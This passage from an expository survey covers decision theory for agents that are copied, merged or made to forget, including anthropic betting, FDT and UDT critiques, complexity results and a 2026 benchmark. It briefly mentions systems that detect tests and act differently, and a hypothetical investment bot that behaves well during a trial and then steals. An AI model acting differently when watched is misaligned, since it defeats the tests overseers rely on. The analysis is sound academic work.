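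Contributors to *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* disagreed about how much this matters. One thought that Drescher had captured a real feature of bargaining, as in the game of dividing $10 with a superintelligence. Another replied that extra predictive power can sometimes harm an agent, and that this is simply part of dealing with other agents. Both could be right. If a designer expects an AI to deal with weaker agents that understand it well, the losses are real whether or not the problem is fair.

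### Supposing that a program had a different output

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) partly to cover predictors like these. An FDT agent treats its decision procedure as a mathematical function and considers what would happen if that function had each possible output. It takes into account how each output would affect everything that depends on the function, including copies, simulations, and predictors that only reason about it. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem whether or not the agent thinks it might be a simulation.

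The function has only one output for a given input, so any supposition that it returns a different one is mathematically false. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition, and that nobody has a good model of how to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as the main open question for their theory.

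Schwarz describes several problems that could arise when an agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer from the one it actually gives. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so it would be true both that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing and that it would contain a million. An agent could try to avoid this by not drawing all the consequences of the supposition. But if it stays certain of basic arithmetic, and basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, its probabilities no longer obey the usual laws. It is also unclear what else to hold fixed, such as whether the function would still have given the same answers to other problems.

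In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has calculated that the predictor expects two-boxing. To evaluate one-boxing under FDT, it must suppose that its own function outputs one-boxing. If this supposition leaves its calculation in place, the opaque box is still empty and the agent should two-box. If the supposition changes the prediction, it must also change some of the mathematics the agent used to calculate the prediction, and FDT has no rule for which parts.

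Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which could be true. This would help an agent that doesn't know its own program. But an AI that can read its source code and has time to work out what it will do could show that this supposition is false too.

Schwarz also rejects some of FDT's recommendations. Suppose you could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend not to target people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant once the blackmailer has made the threat. FDT agents may do better over a lifetime, but that depends on their surroundings, since someone could punish agents for using FDT. An engineer choosing a decision rule for an AI would have to consider which predictors the AI was likely to meet.

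In a mathematical version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor replaces the coin with the millionth decimal digit of pi, asking for $100 if it is even and offering $10,000 if it is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can give each possibility a probability of 1/2 and accept the arrangement. If the digit is even, an agent that has calculated it knows that it could never have received the $10,000. Under UDT, the agent chooses by its prior beliefs, but every program has the results of some calculations built into it before it runs. UDT would need a rule for which of those results to ignore, which is part of the problem of mathematical uncertainty that Dai described in 2026 as still open.

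## What copies want, and agents that choose to make copies

In most of the examples so far, all the copies wanted the same thing, such as more money for a charity. But copies can want different things even if their code and memories match exactly. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares them to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Such preferences are indexical, meaning they concern what happens to "me", "here" or "now", and a description of the world without those words can't express them. Two copies that each want money in "my account" have the same instruction but disagree about where the money should go.

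### The price of a coupon

Armstrong adds a bet to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 on tails. If she buys at price x, she loses x on heads and gains 1 − x at each tails waking. The most she should pay depends on how she combines the gains from the two tails wakings.

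If she wants the money for a cause, the cause profits twice on tails. A policy of buying is then worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2, and she should buy at any price below £2/3. The same is true if she wants to maximise her copies' total wellbeing. If she cares about their average wellbeing, the two purchases on tails count as one, so the policy is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, and she should pay at most £1/2.

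Selfishness is harder to define. Armstrong considers a version with no original Beauty, in which a machine creates one agent on heads and two on tails, in identical rooms. The agents are labelled Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and on heads the machine is equally likely to create either. A *physically* selfish Beauty cares only about the body with her label, so she is indifferent to a world that contains only Snow White. A *psychologically* selfish Beauty does care about that world, because the only agent in it has the same mind as she does. The table shows what a policy of buying is worth to each type of agent.

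| What Beauty cares about | Heads, only Beauty exists (¼) | Heads, only Snow White exists (¼) | Tails, both exist (½) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of all copies | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | £2/3 |
| Average of all copies | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, by body | −x | 0 | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Herself, by mind | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

A causal decision theorist who valued each coupon separately would pay £2/3 as a thirder and £1/2 as a halfer. Armstrong gets both prices from the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, without asking how likely Beauty is to be at one waking rather than another. Beauty's bets may therefore show how she values her copies rather than what she believes about the coin.

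The same method explains a bet based on a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the story, a thirder is so sure he lives in the larger of two possible universes, because it has more observers, that experiments can hardly change his mind. Suppose the larger universe contains a trillion trillion copies of the thirder and the smaller one contains only him. He should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one when betting on the larger universe if he wants the highest total winnings for all the copies, but insist on even odds if he is selfish.

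If Beauty cares about the average wellbeing of everyone, including N other people whom the bet doesn't affect, the most she will pay for it is £(2 + 2N)/(4 + 3N). That is £1/2 if there is nobody else, about 57p with one other person, and close to £2/3 with a hundred. Someone who averages will also prefer some bets to others that are just as likely to win. Suppose humanity has an even chance of reaching a total population of 200 billion and will otherwise stop at 100 billion. A coupon that pays £1 if humanity reaches the larger number is worth two-thirds as much to this person as one that pays £1 on a fair coin toss, because a pound adds less to the average when there are more people. Armstrong notes that this preference looks like a fear of doom but results only from averaging.

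People disagree about how much such results show. One critic thought the match between moral views and rules of belief might be a neat way of calculating with no deeper meaning. A participant in the discussion of *On the anthropic trilemma* argued that beliefs about one's own location have to guide decisions, since otherwise one might as well believe anything. Even if the critic is right, a designer who wants to know which coupons a program will buy has to know the program's goals for its copies.

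### Why a copy should keep to these prices

The calculations above evaluate a policy for every waking. Armstrong uses three assumptions to argue that a copy should follow the policy once it wakes:

- **Consistency over time.** An agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless its later copy forgets the commitment or has different preferences. On Sunday, a Beauty who works for a charity can commit herself to paying up to £2/3.
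- **Irrelevant outside details.** If two problems give identical agents the same choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide alike, however the problems came about. Copies that a machine has just created should therefore act as they would if an earlier Beauty had committed them.
- **Irrelevant inside details.** If two problems allow the same combinations of decisions, and each agent gets the same utility from each combination, the agents should decide alike in both.

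Only selfish copies need the third assumption. They want different things, so no earlier agent's commitment covers them. Identical copies can't choose differently, so either both buy or neither does. In both cases, a psychologically selfish Beauty gets exactly what an agent who averages would get. Armstrong concludes that she should pay the same price, £1/2.

A causal decision theorist can reasonably object that this implicitly relies on evidential decision theory (EDT). If only one copy bought a coupon after tails, an agent who averages would count half the profit, while a selfish buyer would count all of it. The two agents are equivalent only if that case is impossible. Under causal decision theory (CDT), a copy holds the other's decision fixed while considering its own, so it has to consider the case where only one of them buys.

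Armstrong replies that any agent, including a causal one, would want other agents and its own future copies to follow the third assumption. Selfish agents could see it as a deal that benefits all of them. This is a good reason for someone who can still set a policy for other agents. But a copy that is already awake can want everyone else to keep the deal without having a reason to keep it itself. The coupons don't give it one, because a selfish copy gains nothing from another copy's purchase. The price for a charity's agent is therefore better supported than the price for a selfish agent.

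### Linked decisions

Anthropic decision theory extends this approach to agents that aren't identical. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions two agents could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if the agents make it true whenever both believe it.

Suppose two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma. If both believe they will choose alike, each compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates, so the belief is true. If both believe they will choose differently, each expects to do best by defecting while the other cooperates, so both defect and the belief is false.

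An agent following the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using only the ordinary probabilities of events such as coin tosses. CDT also fits this description, with a linking under which the agents choose as if their decisions were independent.

The agents don't have to agree about everything. Suppose two copies raise money for the same cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour and valuing it at an extra 5p. They can safely assume that they will decide alike at prices below £2/3 or above about 72p, but not at prices in between. At those prices neither copy buys, because neither assumes that they will decide alike, so their decisions still match.

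When agents differ more, there may be several ways to link their decisions, each better for one agent than for another. The theory then needs a fair way to divide the gains, which Armstrong does not provide. Updateless decision theory (UDT) also lacks one when agents have different goals.

### "Me" before and after copying

Armstrong's first assumption excludes selfish copies because copying changes what a selfish agent wants. An example in the discussion of Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* shows how. Someone is about to copy an egoist and then offer one of the copies a choice between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, both copies are the egoist's future selves, so the egoist wants the copy with the choice to choose the two units for the other copy. Afterwards, that copy takes the one unit for itself.

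If the egoist expects to be either copy with equal probability, giving is worth 1 and taking is worth 0.5, so the egoist would give up as much as half a unit to commit the copy to giving in advance. An egoistic program that could rewrite itself would therefore stop being an egoist in this sense before anyone copied it. This is what Dai means by saying indexical preferences are not reflectively consistent.

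Just learning where one is can have the same effect. In another of Dai's examples, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one selfish agent, in Room 1, and on tails it creates two, one in each of two rooms. Whoever is in Room 1 can buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Before an agent knows its room, it can plan how much to pay. It will certainly be in Room 1 on heads and has an even chance of being there on tails, so planning to buy at price x is worth ½(1 − x) − ¼x, and it should plan to pay up to $2/3. Once the agent learns that it is in Room 1, it no longer cares about the tails world in which it might have been in Room 2. Buying is now worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, so it will pay at most $1/2. Armstrong responded that learning its room changes the agent's utility as well as its information.

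None of these agents violates a von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axiom at any one time. Before the copying, the egoist has one consistent ranking of lotteries, and afterwards each copy has its own. The VNM theorem doesn't require an agent's utility function to stay the same, or two copies to share one. The conflict therefore doesn't count against the axioms, but an agent that satisfies them at every moment may still want to rewrite itself.

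Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent:

1. Its utility depends on its own perceptions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its future inputs and picks the actions with the most expected reward, is of this type.
2. Its utility depends on the state of the world, and includes a detailed, fixed description of the agent it is supposed to favour.
3. Its utility depends on the state of the world but changes as it learns. It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

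Only the fixed description is reflectively consistent. Agents of the other two types refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for $100 after a coin toss that could have won them $10,000, although before the toss they would have wanted to commit to paying. Dai doubts that the fixed description fits humans, since nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. A commenter replied that a pointer to oneself is enough. A file address, for example, picks out the right file as long as it stays on the same computer. This explains how people can be selfish, but also why copying causes trouble, because a pointer copied to a new machine points at the new machine.

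### Whether updateless decision theory solves this

UDT's utility function takes complete histories as its input. It can rank a history in which the program on machine 1 gets one unit against a history in which the program on machine 2 gets two. But its input doesn't identify which copy is deciding, so it can't favour that copy. It could favour machine 1 by name, but then the copy on machine 2 would also work for machine 1. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai puts "solves" in quotation marks when describing this, because UDT only assumes that the agent has no indexical preferences, and humans seem to have them.

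For someone designing an AI, the assumption is close to a solution, because the designer can choose goals that don't mention "me". An AI that started with indexical goals would also have a reason to replace them. A selfish program that expects to be copied would adopt a goal that covers both copies before the copying happens. If it waited until afterwards, each copy would make its own current preferences permanent, and the two programs' goals would always conflict.

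Applied to people, the assumption leaves the question unanswered. Dai points out that a person could freeze their present selfish values, as the program does. Or they could decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and go back to their earlier values. Someone who went back to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish at all. Decision theory doesn't determine which of these a person should do, and an AI that is supposed to serve people's preferences would need an answer if those people could be copied.

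### Winning a lottery from the inside

An agent that can copy itself can also decide how many copies to make. Suppose a program holds a lottery ticket with a 1/1,000 chance of winning, and pauses before the draw. One instance wakes if the ticket loses, and a million wake if it wins. No instance knows the result when it first wakes. How confident should it be that it has won?

If the number of copies counts, winning has a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 and losing has a weight of 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The probability of having won is then 1,000/1,000.999, or about 99.9%. If the number of copies doesn't count, the probability is still 0.1%. An outside observer would see nothing unusual, since the ticket wins one time in a thousand either way.

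If the program only wants money for a charity, the difference doesn't matter. The charity gets one prize, and the copies only use electricity. A program that wants the highest total pleasure for its copies does have a reason to make them, because a win would please a million copies. Copying doesn't make a win more likely in either case. The puzzle is whether a selfish agent, who wants to know what it will itself experience next, should expect to win.

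Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, makes this harder by merging the copies again. The ticket has a one in a billion chance, a win produces a trillion copies, and after ten seconds of enjoying the win they are combined back into one program. To merge two copies, a computer compares them bit by bit and keeps one program if they match. Yudkowsky considers five responses and is satisfied with none of them:

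- Accept the result. Anyone with a little spare computing power could then steer their own future experience into winning, though nobody else would ever notice.
- Expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen, as Bostrom suggested. This violates the ordinary rules of probability. In the lottery with a 1/1,000 chance, someone who is 99.9% sure of experiencing a win, and certain that a winner will stay a winner, can't also be 99.9% sure of having lost in the end.
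- Deny that anyone has a personal future. Yudkowsky would then have no more reason to expect to be Yudkowsky in five seconds than to be Britney Spears, and selfishness would make no sense.
- Deny that extra copies add weight to an experience. In a universe big enough to contain everything somewhere, this gives as much weight to brains that form briefly by chance as to ordinary ones. It may not stop the trick either, because each copy could see some slightly different detail and forget it before the merger.
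- Follow quantum mechanics, where splitting divides a fixed total weight and merging adds it back together. It is unclear what would play the part of this weight in a computer, where anyone can add more processors.

Even without merging, the order in which someone makes copies seems to matter. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma* considers a person who is copied 99 times, one copy at a time. If the original has a 50% chance of still being the original after each step, the chance after all 99 is 0.5⁹⁹, or practically zero. If all 100 people count equally at the end, the chance is 1/100. One reader said that multiplying the halves was a mistake, and that the chance was 50% at the last step.

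Dai commented on the trilemma that UDT doesn't use expectations about one's own future experience, so the problem doesn't arise for a UDT agent. But people state many of their preferences in terms of those expectations. Suppose you will be tortured in an hour. Should you make 99 copies who won't be tortured, so that you can expect to escape with 99% probability? One person will be tortured whatever you do, and you can't use UDT to decide until you know whether you think the extra copies make the outcome better. Dai had spent a good deal of time trying to make probabilities of future experience work for agents that can copy and merge, but eventually gave up and concluded that such agents shouldn't use them to make decisions. Twelve years after the post, Dai knew of no significant progress.

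### Armstrong's axioms for copying

An agent that relies on its intuitions about copying can lose money. Armstrong (2011), in *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, starts with an agent that has three intuitions. It cares about how its future copies fare on average, because it thinks a hundred copies enjoying the same thing are worth no more than one. Once it is one of several copies, it cares about itself. It also counts copies when it assigns probabilities.

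Suppose this agent enters the lottery with the 1/1,000 chance. Each instance that wakes can bet one chocolate bar and get two back if the ticket has won. Before the draw, a policy of accepting the bet has a 0.001 probability of gaining one bar and a 0.999 probability of losing one, an average loss of 0.998 bars. But an instance that has just woken is 99.9% sure that the ticket has won and expects to gain 0.998 bars, so it accepts. The original agent would pay to stop its copies from having the choice.

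One reader compared this to an agent that knows it will temporarily lose its memory and make bad decisions. Such an agent might sensibly pay to prevent those decisions, and its losses would be limited. Armstrong was more worried about an AI, because people could exploit it repeatedly or it might patch its own goals unpredictably.

Armstrong (2011), in *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma II*, looks for a utility function without this flaw, by assuming that:

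1. the agent places no intrinsic value on having any particular number of copies;
2. its preferences never reverse, so it would not pay today to change a future copy's decision;
3. when only their own pleasures are at stake, all copies decide as the agent would if it had never been copied;
4. no copy has a special status in itself.

From these assumptions, Armstrong derives a single way of valuing copies. Preferences about the world at large count once, however many copies hold them. Personal pleasures add up across copies, and every copy cares about the others' pleasures as much as its own.

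The argument for adding is that averaging distorts simple choices. Suppose an agent can have one chocolate bar now, two in ten minutes or three in twenty. For the middle ten minutes, ten extra copies will exist, and they get no chocolate whatever the agent chooses. If the agent averages, two bars in ten minutes are worth only 2/11, or about 0.18, so it prefers one bar now. Without the copies it would prefer the two bars, which contradicts the third assumption. Adding also removes the reversal in the lottery. A win lets a million copies gain a bar each, so accepting the deal is worth about 999 bars before the draw, and the copies and the original agree.

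But an agent that adds up its copies' rewards has a strong reason to make more copies. The reader who defended the forgetful agent pointed out that if each of the ten extra copies also gets two bars, that option is worth 22 bars, against three for waiting. The agent should then give up as many as 18 bars to have ten copies made, fed and deleted. The reader would reject any decision theory with that result. The first axiom doesn't prevent it, because it only rules out caring about a number for its own sake, like someone who thinks four copies are unlucky. Replying to a different objection, Armstrong agreed that the solution as a whole was counter-intuitive, and described the axioms as idealisations that one might want an AI to follow although humans can't.

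Averaging utility across copies gives an agent a different bad incentive. Another reader said that such an agent should spend everything on lottery tickets and then kill itself wherever it lost, so that only winners count. Armstrong replied that this depends on how the agent values worlds without copies of it, but a program with several copies in one world could still raise the average by deleting the unlucky ones. The VNM axioms allow an agent to add its copies' utilities, average them or ignore the number of copies. A designer who lets a program copy itself has to choose among these, and the choice may affect the program's behaviour more than its decision theory does.

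### A population of learning robots

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a model in which the probabilities needn't depend on one correct way of counting. In the model, a population of robots learns from rewards. At each step, a robot's state and action determine how many robots replace it and what state each one is in. Kosoy scores a policy by the expected utility of a robot drawn at random from the population at a late time.

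A small example shows why ordinary learning fails here. At each step, a red robot turns blue, and a blue robot becomes two robots, one red and one blue. If there is one red robot at the start, there are two robots after two steps, and half of them remember turning red at the second step. After three steps there are three robots, and only a third of them remember it. No fixed probability for that event matches both fractions.

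In this example, a robot could still learn a single set of long-run probabilities. But what the robots remember can also depend on what they do later. Suppose one action makes a robot red or blue with equal chance. If the red robots always duplicate themselves next, two-thirds of the population will remember turning red the last time they took the action. If the blue robots duplicate themselves instead, only a third will. A robot trying to learn how often the action produces red faces something like Newcomb's problem, because its evidence depends on its own policy.

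Kosoy's solution uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which an agent prepares for the worst case among a set of possibilities. An imaginary opponent picks a time and guesses the robots' policy. It simulates the population up to that time, picks one robot at random and makes the agent live through that robot's history. If the agent ever departs from the guessed policy, it gets the best possible reward, so the opponent gains nothing by guessing wrong. Kosoy argues that a typical robot could learn to treat the world this way and would then do nearly as well as this worst-case description allows, which Kosoy expects is the best average result but has not verified. The argument also works if some robots count for more than others, as long as the weighting is fixed.

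The robots can have sensible beliefs under any of these ways of counting, but the designer still has to pick one for the score. Suppose a million robots each play the lottery and every winner makes a million copies of itself. If about 1,000 robots win, there will be about a billion winners and 999,000 losers. A robot drawn at random then has about a 99.9% chance of being a winner, so the policy scores very well, although copying did not raise any robot's chance of winning. Whether this is a success or a loophole depends on what the designer wanted the score to measure.

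### Agents that split in quantum mechanics

In physicist Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, people already split. When someone measures a particle, every possible result happens in its own branch, and the person has a successor in each one. A formula called the Born rule gives each branch a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational agent in such a world should maximise expected utility with these weights in place of probabilities, and the philosopher David Wallace developed the argument. If they are right, at least one kind of copying requires no decision theory beyond expected utility maximisation.

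Price (2008) explains and rejects the argument in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. Deutsch adapts Savage's theory by replacing the possible states of the world with branches, so that an act assigns a reward to each branch. Wallace's axioms describe when one result is "at least as likely" as another. The relation must be transitive, and something must be possible. Adding results to an event can't make it less likely, and makes it more likely unless the added results are certain not to happen. Another principle requires the agent to rank two acts equally if they lead to the same state of the whole branching world.

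Price's first complaint is that the agent isn't uncertain about anything, because it knows that every result will happen. The axiom requires an event to become more likely when more results are added to it, which would be impossible if every result were already maximally likely. So the axioms presuppose something that works like uncertainty without showing what it is.

Some defenders say that the agent is uncertain about which branch it will find itself in. Price replies by imagining someone choosing between plans for a group of children they care about equally. If this person learns that they will be reincarnated as one of the children, they might start to favour that child, but rationality doesn't require it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves suggested that the weights instead measure how much to care about each branch. Price prefers this view, but sees no reason why a rational agent must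 care about branches according to those weights.

In Price's main example, a shark bites off a swimmer's leg. A clinic offers to copy the swimmer's whole body, take a leg from the copy and attach it to the original. The swimmer can be certain of waking up with two legs and still be horrified at what happens to the copy. Putting the copy in another branch with a very low weight doesn't seem to help. Price suggests that an agent with many successors might refuse a modest gain for some of them if it meant letting any others fall below some minimum. The agent might also accept unequal good luck more readily than unequal bad luck, and so play a lottery in which most successors lose a little and one wins the jackpot.

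One could object that such preferences violate very plausible axioms. Price answers with the example of a parent who can leave either $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 each to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, but many people would think it unjust.

Suppose a program can choose between giving two successors a utility of 5 each and giving one 12 and the other 0. If a fair coin decided which successor would exist, the VNM axioms would require the program to choose the second option, because its expected utility is 6 rather than 5. If both successors exist, "one gets 12 and the other gets 0" is a single outcome, and the program can give it any utility, including one lower than it gives to "both get 5". Price in effect treats branches as Dai treated the rooms in the vaccine example, as parts of one world, where an agent may care about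 the combination of results.

Price's objection applies even more directly to software, because nobody doubts that two running copies of a program exist, while physicists dispute whether the other branches do. Software also has no Born rule, though a designer could imitate one by giving each of the million winning copies a millionth of the original 1/1,000 weight. The copies would then turn down the chocolate deal, just as their original wanted. But nothing about the computers makes those weights the right ones, and a program that cared most about its worst-off copy could reject them without breaking any VNM axiom.

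## AI systems that already run as many copies

A company that offers a language model to the public runs many instances of it at once, each in its own conversation. In their study of computational complexity, Tewolde and colleagues suggest that treating these instances as a single agent with imperfect recall can be useful, because each lacks information that others have. How well this description fits depends on how alike the instances are and whether they work towards the same goal.

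### Why a program might forget

Designers sometimes make a program forget on purpose. Tewolde and colleagues repeat Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld's example of a driving assistant that takes over whenever the human driver makes a serious mistake. The assistant has to judge how good the driver is, but privacy rules may forbid it to store anything about the driver. Forgetting could also help an inventor who has to show an idea to an investor to sell it, but fears that the investor will use it without paying. Under one proposal, an AI agent would inspect the idea for the investor and forget it if there were no deal.

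Other systems have imperfect recall because their parts can't communicate. Suppose a company installs a program on many phones to recommend articles and learn which ones people like, but the phones report back only once a day. If every phone follows the same deterministic rule, all the users see the same article and the company learns very little. It does better if each phone picks at random. The driver with two exits also needed separate coins, because indistinguishable copies can't agree on who does what.

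Tests in simulated environments also depend on the system forgetting, since a system that recognises a test can behave differently in it. In 2015, for example, investigators found that Volkswagen had fitted some diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests.

Forgetting can make an agent easier to trust. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a customer deciding whether to use an investment bot that offers a free trial. If the bot remembers when the trial is over, it can behave well until then and steal the customer's money afterwards. The customer expects this and walks away, so neither of them gains. If the bot can't remember whether the trial is over, trying to steal is likely to expose it during the trial, when it has no money to take. It does better by being honest throughout, so the customer can trust it and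 both of them gain.

This can't happen to an agent that acts alone and follows the best policy, because it can always ignore what it remembers. Berker and colleagues prove that whatever such an agent loses by forgetting comes from absentmindedness, chance events or both. Without either, it can plan a route to the best outcome and follow it, because nothing unexpected will happen on the way.

### Instances that are almost copies

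Two instances of a language model are rarely exact copies. According to Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, exact copies would need the same underlying model, stored at the same numerical precision, with the same surrounding software and instructions.

Instructions vary the most. A prompt may contain a date or a user's name, from which an instance can infer something about where it is. Such details often make no difference to what it should do, like the colour of Sleeping Beauty's room in Conitzer's bets. But a prompt can also give an instance its goal. If one instance bargains for a buyer and another for a seller, they have different goals even though they share all their code, so a single-player decision tree doesn't fit them.

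A language model usually samples each word, or part of a word, from a probability distribution, so two instances with the same prompt can give different answers. If a model cooperates with probability 0.7, two independent instances make the same choice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, even though they follow the same policy. Two unrelated calculators, on the other hand, agree on every sum. How often two programs agree is therefore a poor measure of whether one program's choice is evidence about the other's.

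Many systems also have partial memory, and even a little can matter a great deal. In the job where an owner asks a program "stop" or "go" twice, a program without memory can expect 4/3 at best. If it can store one bit recording that it has already answered, it can say "go" the first time and "stop" the second, and get 4. A designer who is free to add that bit does not need to settle how absent-minded agents should reason. The theory matters most where privacy, cost or the purpose of a test rules out the extra memory.

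### How hard the best policy is to find

The ex ante optimal policy is easy to define but can be very hard to calculate. Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected utility, even in problems with one information set and a tree of depth three. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A polynomial-time method does exist for problems with perfect recall.

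An example with two questions shows where the difficulty comes from. An owner gives a program a list of a thousand people and a record of who knows whom, asks it to name someone, erases its memory of the question, and asks again. The program scores 1 if the two answers are different people who know each other, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else has k members. A theorem that Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus published in 1965 implies that no policy does better than picking one of those k people at random each time, which succeeds with probability 1 − 1/k. A general method for calculating the value of the best policy would therefore also give k, and finding the largest such group is a standard NP-hard problem.

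Some of the difficulty remains even when a good approximation is enough. Tewolde and colleagues show that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no method can get arbitrarily close to the best value in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size and the required precision.

Finding the best policy remains NP-hard even without absentmindedness, for teams whose members each act once, but Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) describe some easier cases. In their example, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails after someone rolls a die. They win by matching if the number is even and by differing if it is odd. If neither sees the die and the game tree puts Alice first, the team "forgets" only what Alice chose, and a fast method exists for problems of that kind. If Alice gets a hint about the die and Bob doesn't, the team also seems to forget the hint. But the two choose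 independently, so the tree can put Bob first instead. The hint then arrives after his choice, and the fast method works again. Gimbert and colleagues also show how to convert any problem without absentmindedness into one of the easy kind, but the result may be exponentially larger.

Lowering the standard helps more. An agent using CDT with thirding has no reason to change a policy that is a first-order optimum of expected utility. A computer can find a good approximation to such a policy by following the slope of expected utility uphill, and it can calculate the slope in a single pass down the tree and back, though very high precision is probably still hard. Finding a policy that meets the corresponding standard for EDT with halving is NP-hard, like finding the best policy. So only the weakest of the three standards seems practical for large problems, and even a policy worth 0 met that standard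 in the problem with answers L, C and R.

### A benchmark for forgetful agents

Until recently, researchers mostly studied such problems with pen and paper. In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published a benchmark of 61 problems, with trees of 86 to about 23 million nodes. Some involve an agent that a developer tests before deployment. Others resemble Battleship, except that the player forgets every shot that missed, as a medical program might have to forget the people it rejected. The rest are random trees.

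The researchers compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes, with several methods that search only for first-order optima. One of these, projected gradient descent, repeatedly steps in the direction of the slope and then adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to 1. AMSGrad is a refinement that adapts its step size.

Regret matching instead keeps a running total, for each action, of how much better that action would have done than the current policy, and chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant called RM+ resets a total to zero whenever it becomes negative. RM+ can work quickly, as the absent-minded driver shows. If the driver starts by continuing with probability 0.5, the slopes for continuing and exiting are 3 and 2, so only continuing has a positive total, and the next policy is always to continue.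 Under that policy, exiting has a much higher slope than continuing, so the probability of continuing drops to 0.2. The next two values are about 0.656 and 0.664, very close to the best policy of 2/3.

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best value any method found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
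| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Most runs had a limit of four hours. Gurobi never finished on testing problems with more than about 100,000 nodes, or on the other types with more than about 20,000. Even on a Battleship problem with 1,800 nodes, it took 2 minutes 40 seconds, while RM+ found an equally good policy in 0.03 seconds. On the largest random problem, RM+ took 23 minutes and gradient descent took more than three and a half hours. The researchers tried several settings for each gradient method and reported the one that converged best, which gave those methods an advantage over regret matching, which has no such settings to adjust.

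When Gurobi could confirm the best policy, the faster methods often found it. On a random problem with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a policy worth 0.69 when it ran out of time, while RM+ reached 0.65 and gradient descent 0.55.

Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems on which all the faster methods are likely to do badly. One of them amounts to the following. Twenty indistinguishable instances of a program decide in turn whether to continue a project. If any of the first ten stops, the project is worth 0.1. If the first ten continue but a later one stops, the wasted work brings the value down to −1.9. If all twenty continue, it is worth 8.1. With x as the chance that each instance continues, the expected value is

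0.1 − 2x¹⁰ + 10x²⁰.

The best policy is to always continue. But when x is below about 0.79, raising it slightly lowers the expected value, because this mostly raises the chance of reaching the low-value middle of the project. A method that follows the slope from a random starting value of x therefore has a 79% chance of ending at x = 0, a policy worth 0.1.

### Training one policy for many instances

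Developers also train neural networks by following gradients, which may have implications for models that run as many instances. These implications are inferred from the mathematics, as none of the benchmark's problems involves a trained language model.

Suppose a developer trains one set of parameters and rewards the joint result of all the instances that use it. A small change to the parameters affects every instance, and the gradient of the reward is the sum of the effects of changing each instance separately. It leaves out the extra gain from changing several at once, which is negligible for very small changes. If training converges, it should therefore tend towards a policy that an agent using CDT with thirding would have no reason to change, whatever the model outputs when asked about decision theory. Under such a policy, the instances might coordinate very well, or they might be stuck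 like the twenty that never start the project, where only a large change in all of them would help.

The result also depends on what the developer rewards. Suppose two instances of a model start out cooperating half the time in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If training rewards their total score, it pushes them towards cooperation. If it rewards each instance for its own score and treats the other as part of the environment, it pushes them towards defection, because defecting gains an instance 1 whatever the other does.

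Real training differs from this picture in many ways. Developers estimate slopes from noisy samples, start from a model that has already learned from human writing, and usually reward performance on separate tasks. A neural network also can't adjust its behaviour in each situation independently. Noise might shake a policy out of a bad optimum, and the initial training might place it near a good one. But ordinary training can't be relied on to choose the best policy for all copies.

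### Language models that expect a similar partner

Several experiments have tested how language models act when they have reason to think that a partner will decide as they do. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above and told them to maximise their own points. They also told each model how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage from 0% to 100%, and that the partner knew this too. They collected ten answers from each model at each percentage.

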